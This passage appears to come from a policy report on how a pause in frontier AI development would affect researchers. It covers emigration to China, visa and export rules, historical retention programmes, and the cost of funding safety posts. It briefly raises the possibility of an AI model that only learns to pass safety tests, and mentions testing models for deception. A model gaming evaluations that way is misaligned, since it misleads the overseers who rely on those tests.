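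Junior researchers are the main exception to the finding that local colleagues hardly matter. Another version of Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* found that the quality of the local faculty was very important for doctoral students, who had no professional network elsewhere yet. Azoulay and colleagues left current students out of their data but found larger losses among younger faculty than among older ones. Many alignment researchers are early in their careers and learn by working beside a few experienced people. When a team breaks up, a senior researcher may lose little if the coauthors stay in touch, but the newest member loses most of what made the job useful.

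## Jobs in countries that do not pause

If the United States alone paused, labs elsewhere could recruit the researchers it displaced. Nora Belrose and Holden Karnofsky both raised this problem in the autumn of 2023, though they disagreed about whether a pause was a good idea.

### Who is supposed to leave

Belrose, an interpretability researcher, opposed a pause, arguing that it would move dangerous work to places with weaker rules and leave it to less careful people. She expected the capabilities researchers who cared least about safety to join labs based in countries that had not paused. Many could work remotely and keep their homes in the West. She also expected illegal labs in the pausing countries to rent computers abroad, and other governments to try to attract AI companies while they had a chance to get ahead.

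Karnofsky, who then worked at Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, would have liked the whole world to pause. He worried that campaigning for this might lead only some countries to pause, and many researchers to move elsewhere to work on larger models. Even so, he thought an American moratorium with broad public support would probably be good, even without progress on international enforcement. He had very little confidence in that judgement, but he evidently saw emigration as one drawback among several.

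Both were predicting what capabilities researchers would do, and neither offered numbers. Belrose made a separate argument about alignment researchers. They learn by testing ideas on real systems, she wrote, so a pause would confine them to existing models and their progress would stall. She did not say that they would emigrate, but those who accept her argument have a reason to, because the newest models would be abroad.

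Most alignment researchers also have a strong reason not to move abroad. If they do safety work because they think frontier development is dangerous, they would gain little by joining a foreign lab that was continuing it, unless they believed they could make its models safer. The claim that a pause would drive researchers abroad is therefore much more plausible for capabilities researchers than for alignment researchers.

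### How many researchers move to China now

China has the strongest labs outside the United States, and most of the evidence on emigration is about China. According to the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, three headhunters told the Financial Times in April 2026 that they had helped about 30 AI researchers move from the United States to China in the previous twelve months, up from fewer than ten in the year before that. Their count leaves out everyone who moved without their help and could have risen partly because they won more clients.

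The Economist examined a random sample of 600 papers from the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference. The papers had almost 4,000 authors. Among Chinese researchers with graduate degrees from abroad, 28 per cent had returned to China, compared with 12 per cent in 2019.

The 28 per cent includes people who studied in Britain or Singapore, and people who went home straight after graduating and never had an American job, so it is not a yearly rate of departure from American labs. The Economist also warns that Chinese academics have stronger incentives to publish at NeurIPS, while much of America's best talent works in secretive labs. A returnee who becomes a professor in Beijing will keep appearing in the data, but a former classmate at OpenAI may not, which would make the share who returned look too high.

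A study that followed the same people over time found much less movement. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, looked up 100 Chinese-origin researchers who had papers at NeurIPS in 2019 and worked or studied at American institutions that year. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were in China and three were in other countries. The sample is small, so the true share who went to China could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 17 per cent. It also leaves out anyone who arrived after 2019.

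These figures are small next to the American workforce. A Carnegie China study of 10,280 NeurIPS authors found that 34 per cent, or about 3,500, worked in the United States, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). The sample covered roughly 40 per cent of the conference's authors, so the full number in the United States was probably close to 9,000. The headhunters' 30 clients amount to one in 300 of those 9,000, or one in 170 of the 5,000 technical staff who MIRI estimates work at the top AI companies.

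A separate calculation from Sheehan and Zhuang's result gives a similar answer. Ten departures per hundred over six years is about 1.7 per cent a year. The Economist found that roughly 35 per cent of authors at American institutions had a Chinese undergraduate degree. If only this group moved to China, and did so at that rate, the American workforce would lose 0.6 per cent a year. Among 600 technical safety researchers, that would be about four departures a year. At ten times that rate, 36 safety researchers and 300 of the 5,000 lab staff would leave in the first year.

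Three hundred people could still matter a great deal, because David Luan would trust fewer than 150 with a giant computing budget. Those who have already left were often influential. Of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten, two founded start-ups, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One of the start-ups is Yang Zhilin's Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

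China's labs do not depend on such people, however. The Hoover Institution (2026) studied the 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's seven main papers and found that more than half had never been affiliated with an institution outside China. People who never left also account for much of the growth in China's share of top researchers. InfoCom reports that 69 per cent of the authors with Chinese undergraduate degrees worked in China, up from 57 per cent in 2022.

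In October 2026, The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* reported that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States, only one person had moved the other way. The ratio probably compares people by country of origin, so a Chinese researcher who went home would not count as having moved to China. It suggests that few Americans want to work in China, but it is a poor guide to how many Chinese researchers might return. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* adds that many people in the data chose the United States before the recent visa restrictions and cuts to research funding.

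All these figures also come from a period when the United States was the best place to build frontier models. Kelvin Sun, who co-founded a company that tracks AI talent, told CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* that top researchers care most about pay, computing power and research freedom. An American pause would reduce pay and forbid the most ambitious uses of computing power and research freedom. It would therefore probably cause much more migration than there is now.

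### What Chinese employers offer

The most senior recruit so far is Wu Yonghui, who spent 17 years at Google and became a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind. He joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in February 2025. According to Segye Ilbo, the company put him in charge of basic research at its main AI group and had him report directly to the chief executive.

Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent later that year. Bloomberg (2025) cited one person who said Tencent had offered him up to 100 million yuan, or about $14 million, but it did not specify what he had to do to earn the maximum. Tencent posted a picture of a headline about the pay stamped "rumor", but did not say which part was wrong. Yao became the company's chief AI scientist and took charge of its language models and computing infrastructure.

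Both men, like the other senior recruits Segye Ilbo names, work mainly on making models more capable. Xu Jiang comes closest to being an alignment researcher. He worked at OpenAI from 2019 to 2023 and co-wrote the paper that introduced InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. He then founded a robotics company in Shenzhen. His career fits the earlier point that this kind of safety work is easy to use elsewhere, but it doesn't show that Chinese companies are looking for alignment researchers.

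Ordinary offers are much lower than Yao's. A postdoctoral researcher in Singapore told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that leading Chinese technology companies paid technical managers 2 million to 3 million yuan (roughly $290,000 to $430,000) a year. Epoch AI estimates that most frontier-lab researchers earn more than twice as much. But if a pause cut American pay to $350,000, as in the earlier example, a Chinese offer could match it. The headhunters say that lower taxes and living costs already make some Chinese packages worth more than Californian ones.

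Some recruits leave. Wu Yi, a former OpenAI researcher, returned to China in 2020 to teach at Tsinghua University and left for Meta in April 2026. Lianhe Zaobao's sources say that Meta offered good terms and that he had found it hard to adapt to Tsinghua. VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI* describes a researcher who left a Singaporean lab for Tencent and resigned within nine months.

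### Citizenship, family and American visas

A Chinese citizen can go home without a visa, speaks the language and often has parents there. Early-career returnees told The Economist that being near family was one of their main reasons for going back. An American with a working spouse and two children at school in Berkeley faces a much bigger change. China has introduced a visa for foreign scientists and offered generous grants, but neither solves the problem of a spouse's career.

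The Economist's figure of 35 per cent suggests that about a third of American AI researchers could make the easier kind of move to China. The share at frontier labs may be lower. Of 483 people who contributed to GPT-5, 15 per cent had at least one Chinese degree, although the 483 included marketing and design staff. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for alignment researchers.

American immigration law could push some researchers out of the country. Many foreign researchers hold an H-1B visa, which ties them to an employer. If they lose the job, they usually have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change to a different visa or leave. If a pause closed several teams at once, hundreds of people would face this deadline while few companies were hiring. Some would go abroad even after turning down foreign offers for years.

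New employers may also hesitate to sponsor them. According to RIETI's *China in Transition*, the $100,000 fee on new H-1B applications is likely to make foreign researchers harder to hire, especially for start-ups and universities. When the fee began in 2025, it applied mainly to people recruited from outside the United States, so someone already in California could usually change jobs without triggering it. Universities and nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the annual limit on new H-1B visas, so a displaced foreigner might get permission to work for a safety nonprofit more easily than for a bank.

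### American rules on working for foreign firms

A government that wanted to stop researchers from leaving could restrict the work they do abroad. The closest precedent dates from October 2022, when the US Commerce Department began to require licences for Americans who help certain Chinese factories develop or make advanced chips. Earlier export rules had mostly covered goods, software and technical information, but this one covered a person's work even if they took nothing across a border.

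Companies reacted within days. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. Yangtze Memory, a Chinese chipmaker, reportedly asked Americans in important technical posts to leave.

The rule covers American citizens, permanent residents and anyone physically in the United States. It does not stop an American from training language models for a Chinese company, but Congress could write a similar rule for frontier AI. The table shows how such a rule would combine with immigration law.

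| Researcher in the United States | If the job ends | Visa needed to work in China | Bound by such a rule after moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| American citizen born in the US | Can stay | Yes | Yes |
| American citizen born in China | Can stay | Yes, as China does not recognise dual citizenship | Yes |
| Chinese citizen with permanent US residence | Can stay | No | Yes, until they give up residence |
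| Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa | Usually has 60 days to find a sponsor | No | No |
| Other foreign citizen on an H-1B visa | Usually has 60 days to find a sponsor | Yes | No |

Chinese citizens on temporary visas would be the easiest for a Chinese lab to recruit, the most likely to have to leave, and the hardest to enforce American law against once they left. Letting them stay without an employer during a pause would probably keep more of them in the United States than a ban on foreign work would.

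A rule of this kind could also apply to alignment researchers. An American who trained a foreign lab's models on human feedback might legally count as helping the lab build a frontier model. The drafters would have to decide whether to exempt safety work and how to recognise it.

### China's travel controls

China has made it harder for some AI researchers to leave, which may also discourage others from moving there. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported in May 2026 that some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before travelling abroad. Officials chose people by their importance to the country rather than by rank or employer. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that some had to hand their passports to their companies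 and could not appeal to a court.

In September the authorities told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children needed approval to travel too, even for short trips (The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026). Under separate rules that took effect on 15 September, citizens who break the law abroad can lose the right to leave China for between six months and three years after they return, and those who break technology export rules can also face exit bans. A political scientist quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) said the offences were vague and easy to adjust.

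A researcher who planned to work in Hangzhou for three years and then return to California would have to consider that China might not let them leave. The controls most affect the people Chinese companies most want, because a researcher who runs an important project is more likely to need approval to leave. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* argues that the policy may discourage Chinese researchers abroad from going home. The policy might also prompt young engineers in China to leave before they become important enough to restrict.

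There are no good data yet on either effect. The headhunters' figures predate the May report. At least one senior researcher, Yonglong Tian, who had worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, joined Tencent in July, after the report. Wu Yi's departure shows that a professor could still leave in April, though his negotiations with Tsinghua reportedly took months.

### What top inventors did when taxes changed

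Economists have studied how much money it takes to move highly skilled people between countries. In *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2016) used patent records to follow inventors from 1977 onwards and compared their locations with top income tax rates. They focused mainly on "superstar" inventors, the 1 per cent with the most and best-cited patents.

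A simple comparison of countries would be misleading, because a government that cuts taxes may also be doing other things that attract inventors. To account for this, Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2015), in an earlier version of the study, compared superstars with slightly less successful inventors in the same country and year. Both groups had the same universities, visa system and economy, but the superstars were more likely to earn enough to pay the top tax rate. If superstars in particular left after a tax rise, the tax was probably the reason.

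Foreign superstar inventors responded to taxes much more than those in their home country. The study measures this response as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of inventors when the share of extra income they keep rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity was about 1 for foreign superstars and about 0.03 for those in their home country. If a country with 1,000 superstars of each kind raised its top tax rate from 40 to 46 per cent, they would keep 54 cents of each extra dollar instead of 60, a fall of 10 per cent. The country would then have about 100 fewer foreign superstars and about three fewer of its own.

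These elasticities describe responses to tax rates, which according to the study are not necessarily the same as responses to income. If they did apply to income, the fall in American pay from $600,000 to $350,000 in the earlier example would cut the number of foreign researchers by about 42 per cent and the number of Americans by less than 2 per cent. Part of the fall in foreign researchers would come from people who never arrive, so not all of the 42 per cent would be departures.

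The analysis covers eight rich countries but not China. A German chemist who moved to Switzerland in 1990 did not risk losing the right to travel. Few alignment researchers resemble the top 1 per cent of inventors, and some would refuse to work for a racing lab at any salary. These differences suggest that a pause would lead fewer people to move abroad than the elasticities imply. However, a ban would stop capabilities researchers from doing their work at home, which a tax rise does not do to inventors, so they might leave to continue it even if a foreign lab paid less.

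The difference between natives and foreigners is more likely to carry over than its exact size, since foreigners have already moved once and often have a home country to return to. It may matter just as much that inventors at multinational companies responded more to tax differences, presumably because their employer could transfer them. They responded less to taxes in a country where the company did much of its research.

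If an American law stopped AI work in California but did not cover American companies' foreign offices, Google could offer its researchers a transfer to Google DeepMind in London, where they would keep their employer and many of their colleagues. Britain might gain more American researchers from such a pause than China would.

### Safety jobs abroad

London is also the most realistic foreign destination for alignment researchers. Besides Google DeepMind's safety teams, it has the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. An American who moved there would still work in English and could keep most of their coauthors. The main drawback would be the AI Security Institute's lower pay.

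Canada has fewer jobs but some prominent ones. In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that tries to design safer kinds of AI. The Canadian government set up an AI safety institute in 2024 with 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, though much of the institute's research happens at universities. For a researcher whose American visa is about to expire, Montreal or Toronto may be the nearest place to continue working.

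Singapore's AI Safety Institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, is small. The city attracts many Chinese AI researchers and was their fifth most popular place for postgraduate study in Carnegie China's data, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*. The European Union's AI Office in Brussels employs technical specialists to enforce the EU's AI law. Most of its posts are for EU citizens, and the work involves checking companies more than doing original research.

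China has alignment research groups at Peking University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Concordia AI in Beijing works on safety policy. But there are few such groups, and a foreigner would need to find one willing to work in English.

A researcher who moved from Berkeley to the AI Security Institute in London would still work on safety, but the United States would lose some of its ability to judge whether the pause could safely end. That might matter if its government relied on its own experts. A more immediate limit is how many people these employers can hire. The institute has about 50 technical safety staff, and if 10 per cent of 600 technical researchers applied, it would have to more than double that number to take them all.

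A safety job at a foreign frontier lab is harder to judge. After a one-country pause, the most dangerous new models would come from labs that had not stopped, and those labs might have few people who could test them. An experienced alignment researcher could do more good there than in Berkeley, where no new models would arrive. But a lab can use safety work to release a model sooner, and it may not let its researchers publish. Travel controls could also keep a researcher from meeting former colleagues.

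The public evidence gives little reason to expect many researchers to move to countries that do not pause. American stem-cell scientists had plenty of offers from abroad after 2001, but most stayed. American alignment researchers appear to have fewer offers from such countries, and could legally continue their work at home.

### Can control of chips contain the problem?

The MIRI Technical Governance Team has replied to the objection that AI development would continue in countries outside an agreement, mainly by arguing that researchers need chips. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them. Only ASML makes the machines that print the smallest circuits, and three Korean and American firms dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. A coalition that controlled these companies could refuse to supply outsiders,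 whose existing chips would gradually wear out.

This would reduce the demand for émigrés. A foreign lab has little reason to pay millions for an expert in large training runs if it can't carry one out, and the expert has little reason to go. It would help less with researchers who find ways to train models with less computation. Suppose a country outside the coalition has a hundredth of the chips it needs. If its researchers halved the requirement every year, they would close the gap in under seven years. The MIRI team accepts that this could happen eventually, but thinks it would take a country with few chips many years.

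The argument also assumes that both the United States and China join. The team thinks the leading country acting alone would most likely fail, because the second-place country would catch up and carry on. China already has many chips, strong labs and thousands of researchers. Controlling chips is therefore a good answer to worries about a small country that refuses to join, but Belrose and Karnofsky were worried about rivals that could already compete.

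Under MIRI's proposal, member countries would forbid their citizens to fund, teach, supervise or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world, and researchers who broke the rule would risk arrest. Members would also discourage people with sensitive knowledge from visiting countries that ran banned projects. Interviews with researchers and other monitoring would help detect secret moves.

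These duties would deter a researcher who hoped to return to California or had family there. They would have much less effect on someone going home for good to a country that does not extradite its citizens. Someone who secretly worked for a foreign lab from a house in Palo Alto would be difficult to find, though easy to arrest once found. If the United States paused and China did not, the same rule would bind mainly Americans, who are the least likely to move to China.

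Alignment researchers could move between member countries without breaking these rules, as long as the ban did not cover their methods. The MIRI team also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research at home, partly because a foreign lab would then have to offer more to hire them.

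## Funded safety posts as a destination

The MIRI team's proposal to pay former AI developers to do safer research at home has precedents. In the 1990s, Western donors paid Soviet scientists to stay in research, and the United States paid its own nuclear weapons designers to keep working after it stopped testing bombs. Both efforts kept people in research, but the Soviet grants worked best where scientists had few other ways to earn a living.

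### Emergency grants for Soviet scientists

In December 1992 the financier George Soros promised $100 million to support scientists in the former Soviet Union. His International Science Foundation began with cash grants of $500, then about a year's salary for a scientist. Applicants needed three papers in approved journals since 1988. They also had to declare that they would spend most of 1993 on their research, and that in 1992 they had earned no more than $1,000 and worked abroad for no more than three months. Every applicant who met these conditions got the money, and nobody checked how they spent their time afterwards.

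The rule about papers let Ganguli compare scientists who were otherwise very similar. For example, two physicists might each have published two papers in 1992. If one had also published a paper in 1988, while the other's earlier paper came out in 1987, only the first qualified for the grant. A one-year gap is unlikely to reflect a difference in talent or ambition, so if their careers later diverged, the grant was probably the reason.

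In the 2011 version of the study, scientists just below the cut-off published an average of 3.5 papers between 1994 and 2002, and a grant added 4.8 papers. Only half of these scientists published anything between 1998 and 2002, and a grant raised that share by 40 percentage points. The published article, Ganguli (2017), also concludes that the grants more than doubled publications near the cut-off and kept scientists in research.

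The 40-point figure is less precise than it looks. Many eligible scientists never applied, and some who seemed ineligible got grants anyway, so crossing the cut-off raised the chance of a grant by only about 15 percentage points. This means a 40-point effect among recipients would appear as a gap of only roughly 6 points between eligible and ineligible scientists, and a small error in measuring that gap would produce a large error in the estimated effect. The study also counts anyone who published as still in science, so a full-time trader who wrote one paper at weekends would be included.

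The grant made scientists outside Moscow much more likely to stay in science, but it had no detectable effect on whether Moscow scientists stayed in science, probably because the city had better-paid jobs and more foreign funders. Among Moscow scientists who kept publishing, the grant did seem to reduce emigration by 32 percentage points.

AI researchers in San Francisco have far better outside options than scientists in Moscow did in 1993. A small grant would therefore probably do little to keep an alignment researcher in the field if they could earn $600,000 elsewhere. It might do more for a doctoral student who had lost a stipend and only needed to get through the next year.

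### Paying weapons scientists for peaceful research

Western governments worried that unpaid Soviet weapons scientists would sell their knowledge to hostile states. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began funding civilian projects in 1994. A sister centre in Kyiv followed a year later.

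Scientists applied in teams through their institutes, and their own government had to approve each proposal. American officials then checked that the work was scientifically sound and had no military use. For example, they turned down a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once because it could also have launched several warheads. They normally required at least half of a team's scientists to be senior weapons scientists.

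The centres paid scientists directly rather than through their institutes. According to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, in their personal bank accounts. The average wage was about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. The centres also bought equipment and paid for trips to conferences, while the institutes received up to 10 per cent of a project's cost for overheads such as heat and electricity.

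By March 2001 the two centres had received $328.5 million for projects. In 2000, American money supported about 6,500 of an estimated 30,000 to 75,000 senior scientists. Most worked on the projects only part-time, and three-quarters worked on them for four and a half months or less that year. The auditors had no right to find out what the scientists did for the rest of the year.

In *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (1998), Alessi and Lehman credited the Moscow centre with keeping thousands of weapons scientists at home. But many of those scientists might have stayed anyway. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Ball and Gerber looked for better evidence by surveying 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at twenty Russian institutes. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq.

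Scientists with Western grants were less willing to go. Ball said in a 2004 talk on the survey that 12 per cent of grant recipients were willing, compared with 25 per cent of everyone else, according to the Wilson Center's summary, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*. A 2005 conference paper with the same title reports that Russian grants made no difference. Western grants may have paid more, or brought friendships with foreign colleagues that scientists did not want to lose.

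The grants may have had little effect. Scientists who won Western money may already have been more sympathetic to the West, and the survey had no cut-off like Soros's to separate the two explanations. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey missed many of the people who knew most about nuclear weapons. The Moscow centre's American programme paid for the survey, which partly assessed the programme's own work.

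Few of the scientists who said they would consider such a job seem to have taken one. Schweitzer wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. Most of those who left took other work at home, as did most who left Soviet science in general.

A separate US Department of Energy programme shows how retention money can drift from its purpose. The department claimed to have supported more than 16,770 scientists. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined projects involving about 6,450 of them and found that more than half did not claim any weapons experience. Congress had meant the money for Soviet-era weapons designers, but ten institutes told the auditors that it helped them recruit and keep younger scientists who might otherwise have emigrated. The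 department also had no plan for ending the programme, although a senior Russian official said his country no longer needed it.

A fund for displaced AI researchers could drift from its purpose in the same way. Universities would have a reason to describe ordinary machine-learning projects as safety research, and the easiest people to support would be those who had never planned to leave.

### Weapons designers after the last test

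American weapons designers are a closer match for AI researchers in one respect, because the government stopped a central part of their work while the country stayed rich. At the height of the Cold War, the United States tested about one nuclear weapon a week. President George H. W. Bush signed a nine-month moratorium in 1992, Bill Clinton extended it, and the country had still not tested another weapon by 2016. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) describes what replaced the tests.

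Congress required the government by law to preserve the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons. Victor Reis, then a senior official at the Department of Energy, led the team that designed the new programme. The laboratories would learn enough physics to predict, without test explosions, whether ageing weapons still worked. Each of the three main laboratories got a major new facility and a dedicated supercomputer. The planners wanted computers 10,000 times faster than the best of 1993 within ten years, partly because the last experts who had worked on underground tests were close to retirement.

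The team expected the programme to cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, about as much as testing had. Designers could stay with their employer and apply much of their knowledge to a difficult new problem. They could also publish some of their work, particularly on fusion, which kept them in touch with universities.

The laboratories still had staffing problems despite generous funding. Seven years after the moratorium began, the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999) found an ageing workforce uncertain about its future, strong competition for technical talent and weak arrangements for passing on knowledge. Its first recommendation was that political leaders keep telling staff that their mission was vital. It also wanted the laboratories to have more freedom over personnel matters so they could compete with other employers. Staffing seems to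 have improved by 2005, since GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* described recruitment and retention as "generally effective", despite slow security clearances and a shrinking pool of candidates.

Reis and colleagues helped to create or run the stockpile stewardship programme they praise. Critics thought it was far too expensive. *The Stockpile Stewardship Charade*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that the government could save or redirect more than half the budget even if it kept a very large arsenal. The critics also complained that the programme gave the laboratories a stable workforce and new investment, but a government trying to keep AI researchers in safety work would want the same result.

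Weapons designers had few other lawful employers, so the comparison with AI researchers is weaker on outside options. The law also required the laboratories to stay ready to resume testing, whereas supporters of a long AI pause might not want to pay people to stay ready to resume frontier training.

### How much money there is

Nobody seems to have published a full account of AI safety spending in 2026. The figures below combine budgets from different years with a rough calculation for the labs, so they show only the general scale.

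| Source | Yearly amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | $110–130 million | Rough estimates for 2024 |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $86 million | £66 million a year, at $1.30 to the pound |
| CAISI | About $10 million | Recent American budgets |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | About $7 million | 50 million Canadian dollars over five years |
| Pay for safety staff at frontier labs | $85–373 million | 85 to 373 people at $1 million each |

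The lab figure combines Epoch AI's estimate of typical lab pay with McAleese's count for the low end and Glass.ai's for the high end. The high end is probably too high because Glass.ai defined safety staff so broadly.

Safety funding outside the labs totals a little over $200 million. About half of the philanthropic part came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Most of this money already goes to things like salaries, policy work or testing, so a funder could not simply redirect it to displaced researchers.

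Much more money could become available from AI companies' shares. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation received a stake then worth about $130 billion and promised to spend $25 billion on health and what it calls AI resilience. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and the company has matched some employees' share donations. Few of these pledges are specifically for alignment research, and none of the donors has to spend the money during a pause.

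A pause could also lower the value of donors' lab shares just when researchers needed the money. A donor with $1 billion in lab shares would have $300 million left if their value fell by 70 per cent. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives heavily to AI safety, was also an early investor in Anthropic. A donor who wanted to help during a pause could sell some lab shares beforehand and move the money into assets less exposed to AI.

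### What it would cost

Three simple calculations give the approximate cost of supporting researchers during a pause. They cover pay only.

| Plan | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pay today's technical field a good nonprofit salary | 600 × $300,000 | $180 million |
| Match an outside offer of $600,000 | 600 × $600,000 | $360 million |
| Also employ former capabilities researchers | 2,000 × $600,000 | A further $1.2 billion |

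The first plan would cost nearly as much as all current spending outside the labs, and the second would cost considerably more. With the 2,000 newcomers, the second plan would cost $1.56 billion a year, about seven times that spending. This is too much for today's safety donors, but it is about a third of what the United States planned to spend each year on its nuclear laboratories in the 1990s, even before adjusting for inflation.

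A rescue could cost much less, because nonprofits and government institutes already pay most of the 600. If job losses were limited to the roughly 90 people at frontier companies, paying them $300,000 each would cost $27 million a year. With Glass.ai's broader count of 373 people, it would cost $112 million a year. A few large donors could probably pay either amount.

Matching $600,000 might also be unnecessary. In the earlier model of who stays, with a mean mission value of $300,000 and outside pay of $350,000 during a pause, 61 per cent of researchers stay if safety pay is $200,000 and 85 per cent stay if it is $300,000. Among 600 researchers, the higher salary keeps about 508 instead of 364 and increases the wage bill from $73 million to $152 million a year. Each extra person costs about $550,000 a year because the 364 who would have stayed anyway also get the raise.

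A funder could save money by paying more only to people with good outside offers. But colleagues who do the same work for half the pay would probably object, and everyone would have a reason to collect job offers.

Computing power would add to these costs. If each researcher used eight rented chips around the clock at $3 an hour per chip, the yearly bill would be about $210,000 per researcher, or $126 million for 600 people and $547 million for 2,600. Theorists would need much less computing power, and anyone training large models would need more. Labs whose chips sat idle during a pause could donate time on them if the treaty allowed the experiments.

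Funding AI researchers also takes far more money than funding Soviet scientists did. A mid-level Russian researcher in the mid-1990s earned roughly $100 a month, according to the National Academies, so five days' work at the Moscow centre's later rates would have paid as much as a month at the institute. Soros could offer 26,000 people a year's salary for $13 million, which would pay only 43 alignment researchers $300,000 each.

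### Why money cannot quickly create posts

McAleese's growth rate is a better guide than job boards to how many displaced researchers the field could employ, because one advertisement may cover several hires and some organisations advertise all year without a particular vacancy. A field of 730 people that grows by 21 per cent a year adds about 150 posts in the first year, as well as replacing people who leave. If it kept growing by 21 per cent a year, it would take about seven years to add 2,000 posts.

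A shortage of experienced supervisors is one reason the field doesn't grow faster. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It found that even organisations with money could not take on many junior researchers, because each senior researcher can supervise only a few people well. They therefore looked for people who could choose their own research direction and work with little help.

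Hiring is also slow because supervisors' time is scarce and a bad hire takes up much of it. Managers therefore prefer people whom they or trusted colleagues have worked with. Some managers found that even a three-month fellowship was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. A capabilities researcher might have excellent references from famous engineers but none from anyone in alignment.

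Supervision limits how fast the field can grow. As an invented example, suppose the 600 researchers include 120 leads who each supervise four people. If every lead took on two more, the field could add 240 people immediately. Suppose also that every two years, one in ten of the people under supervision becomes a lead and takes on six people. The field could then have added about 740 people after two years and 1,550 after four, but it could not reach 2,000 added until the sixth year. More money would not speed this up much unless it persuaded experienced leads to join from elsewhere.

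The interviews are good evidence that managers see supervision as the problem, but they do not measure how much it slows growth. MATS Research describes the results as impressions rather than a quantitative study. It also raises money to train junior researchers, so it has a reason to emphasise problems that training could solve. Some larger organisations told it that they had people free to supervise but could not get approval for new posts. Extra funding or a manager willing to approve the posts could help those organisations straight away.

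A pause might also ease the shortage because senior safety researchers at labs would no longer have to prepare for model launches, so they might have more time to supervise. The interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which could let an organisation assess four or five times as many candidates as longer projects do, but would produce less research. A funder preparing for a pause could pay for these trials now and train more leads before it needs them.

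### Would former capabilities researchers be useful?

Former capabilities researchers would probably be most useful in safety work that resembles their old jobs. At frontier labs, some safety staff turn research ideas into changes in commercial models, for example by reducing harmful answers without making the model worse at coding. MATS Research found that labs often fill these posts with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems. But a long halt might leave safety staff with few new models to work on.

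Researchers who move into safety work could also build software for experiments, run evaluations and check code that AI systems write. Interviewees at frontier labs said that experienced engineers use AI coding tools much better than beginners because they notice and correct bad designs.

Most former capabilities researchers would be less prepared to choose which alignment problems to work on. The interviewees called this skill research taste: recognising which questions are worth pursuing and how large a project to attempt. People who have led capabilities teams have plenty of taste in their own field, and some of it would transfer. But a capabilities team can usually test whether a model has improved, while an alignment researcher may have to work out whether a well-behaved model is safe or has only learned to pass the tests.

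Suppose each convert at first produces a quarter as much useful alignment research as an established researcher. The 2,000 converts would then do the work of 500 established researchers for $1.2 billion a year, or $2.4 million per established researcher replaced. Retaining an established researcher would cost $300,000 to $600,000 a year. A funder with limited money should therefore retain existing safety researchers first, then hire the few capabilities researchers who could soon lead teams. Hiring 200 such capabilities researchers at $600,000 each would cost $120 million a year.

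Some researchers who move to safety posts might continue their capabilities work as safety research. An engineer who has spent ten years making training more efficient may sincerely believe that a more efficient method would help safety. The officials who turned down the satellite rocket faced the same problem, but they could consult an established list of what makes a missile dangerous. Reviewers of AI projects would often have to guess whether a method would make future models more powerful.

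A government might still pay for converts whose research was not very useful. The Moscow centre's main purpose was to keep weapons scientists away from hostile states, and cancer drugs or safer reactors were a bonus. If a former capabilities researcher would otherwise help a foreign lab build the models that a pause was meant to prevent, $600,000 a year could be a reasonable price even for mediocre alignment work. Such a programme should therefore select people whom foreign labs want to hire, who may not be the people most likely to become good alignment researchers.

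## How the terms of a pause change where people go

Capabilities researchers' choices depend heavily on which labs a pause covers, because any lab outside it can keep hiring for the same work. Alignment researchers' choices depend more on which research the pause still allows.

### When one company stops

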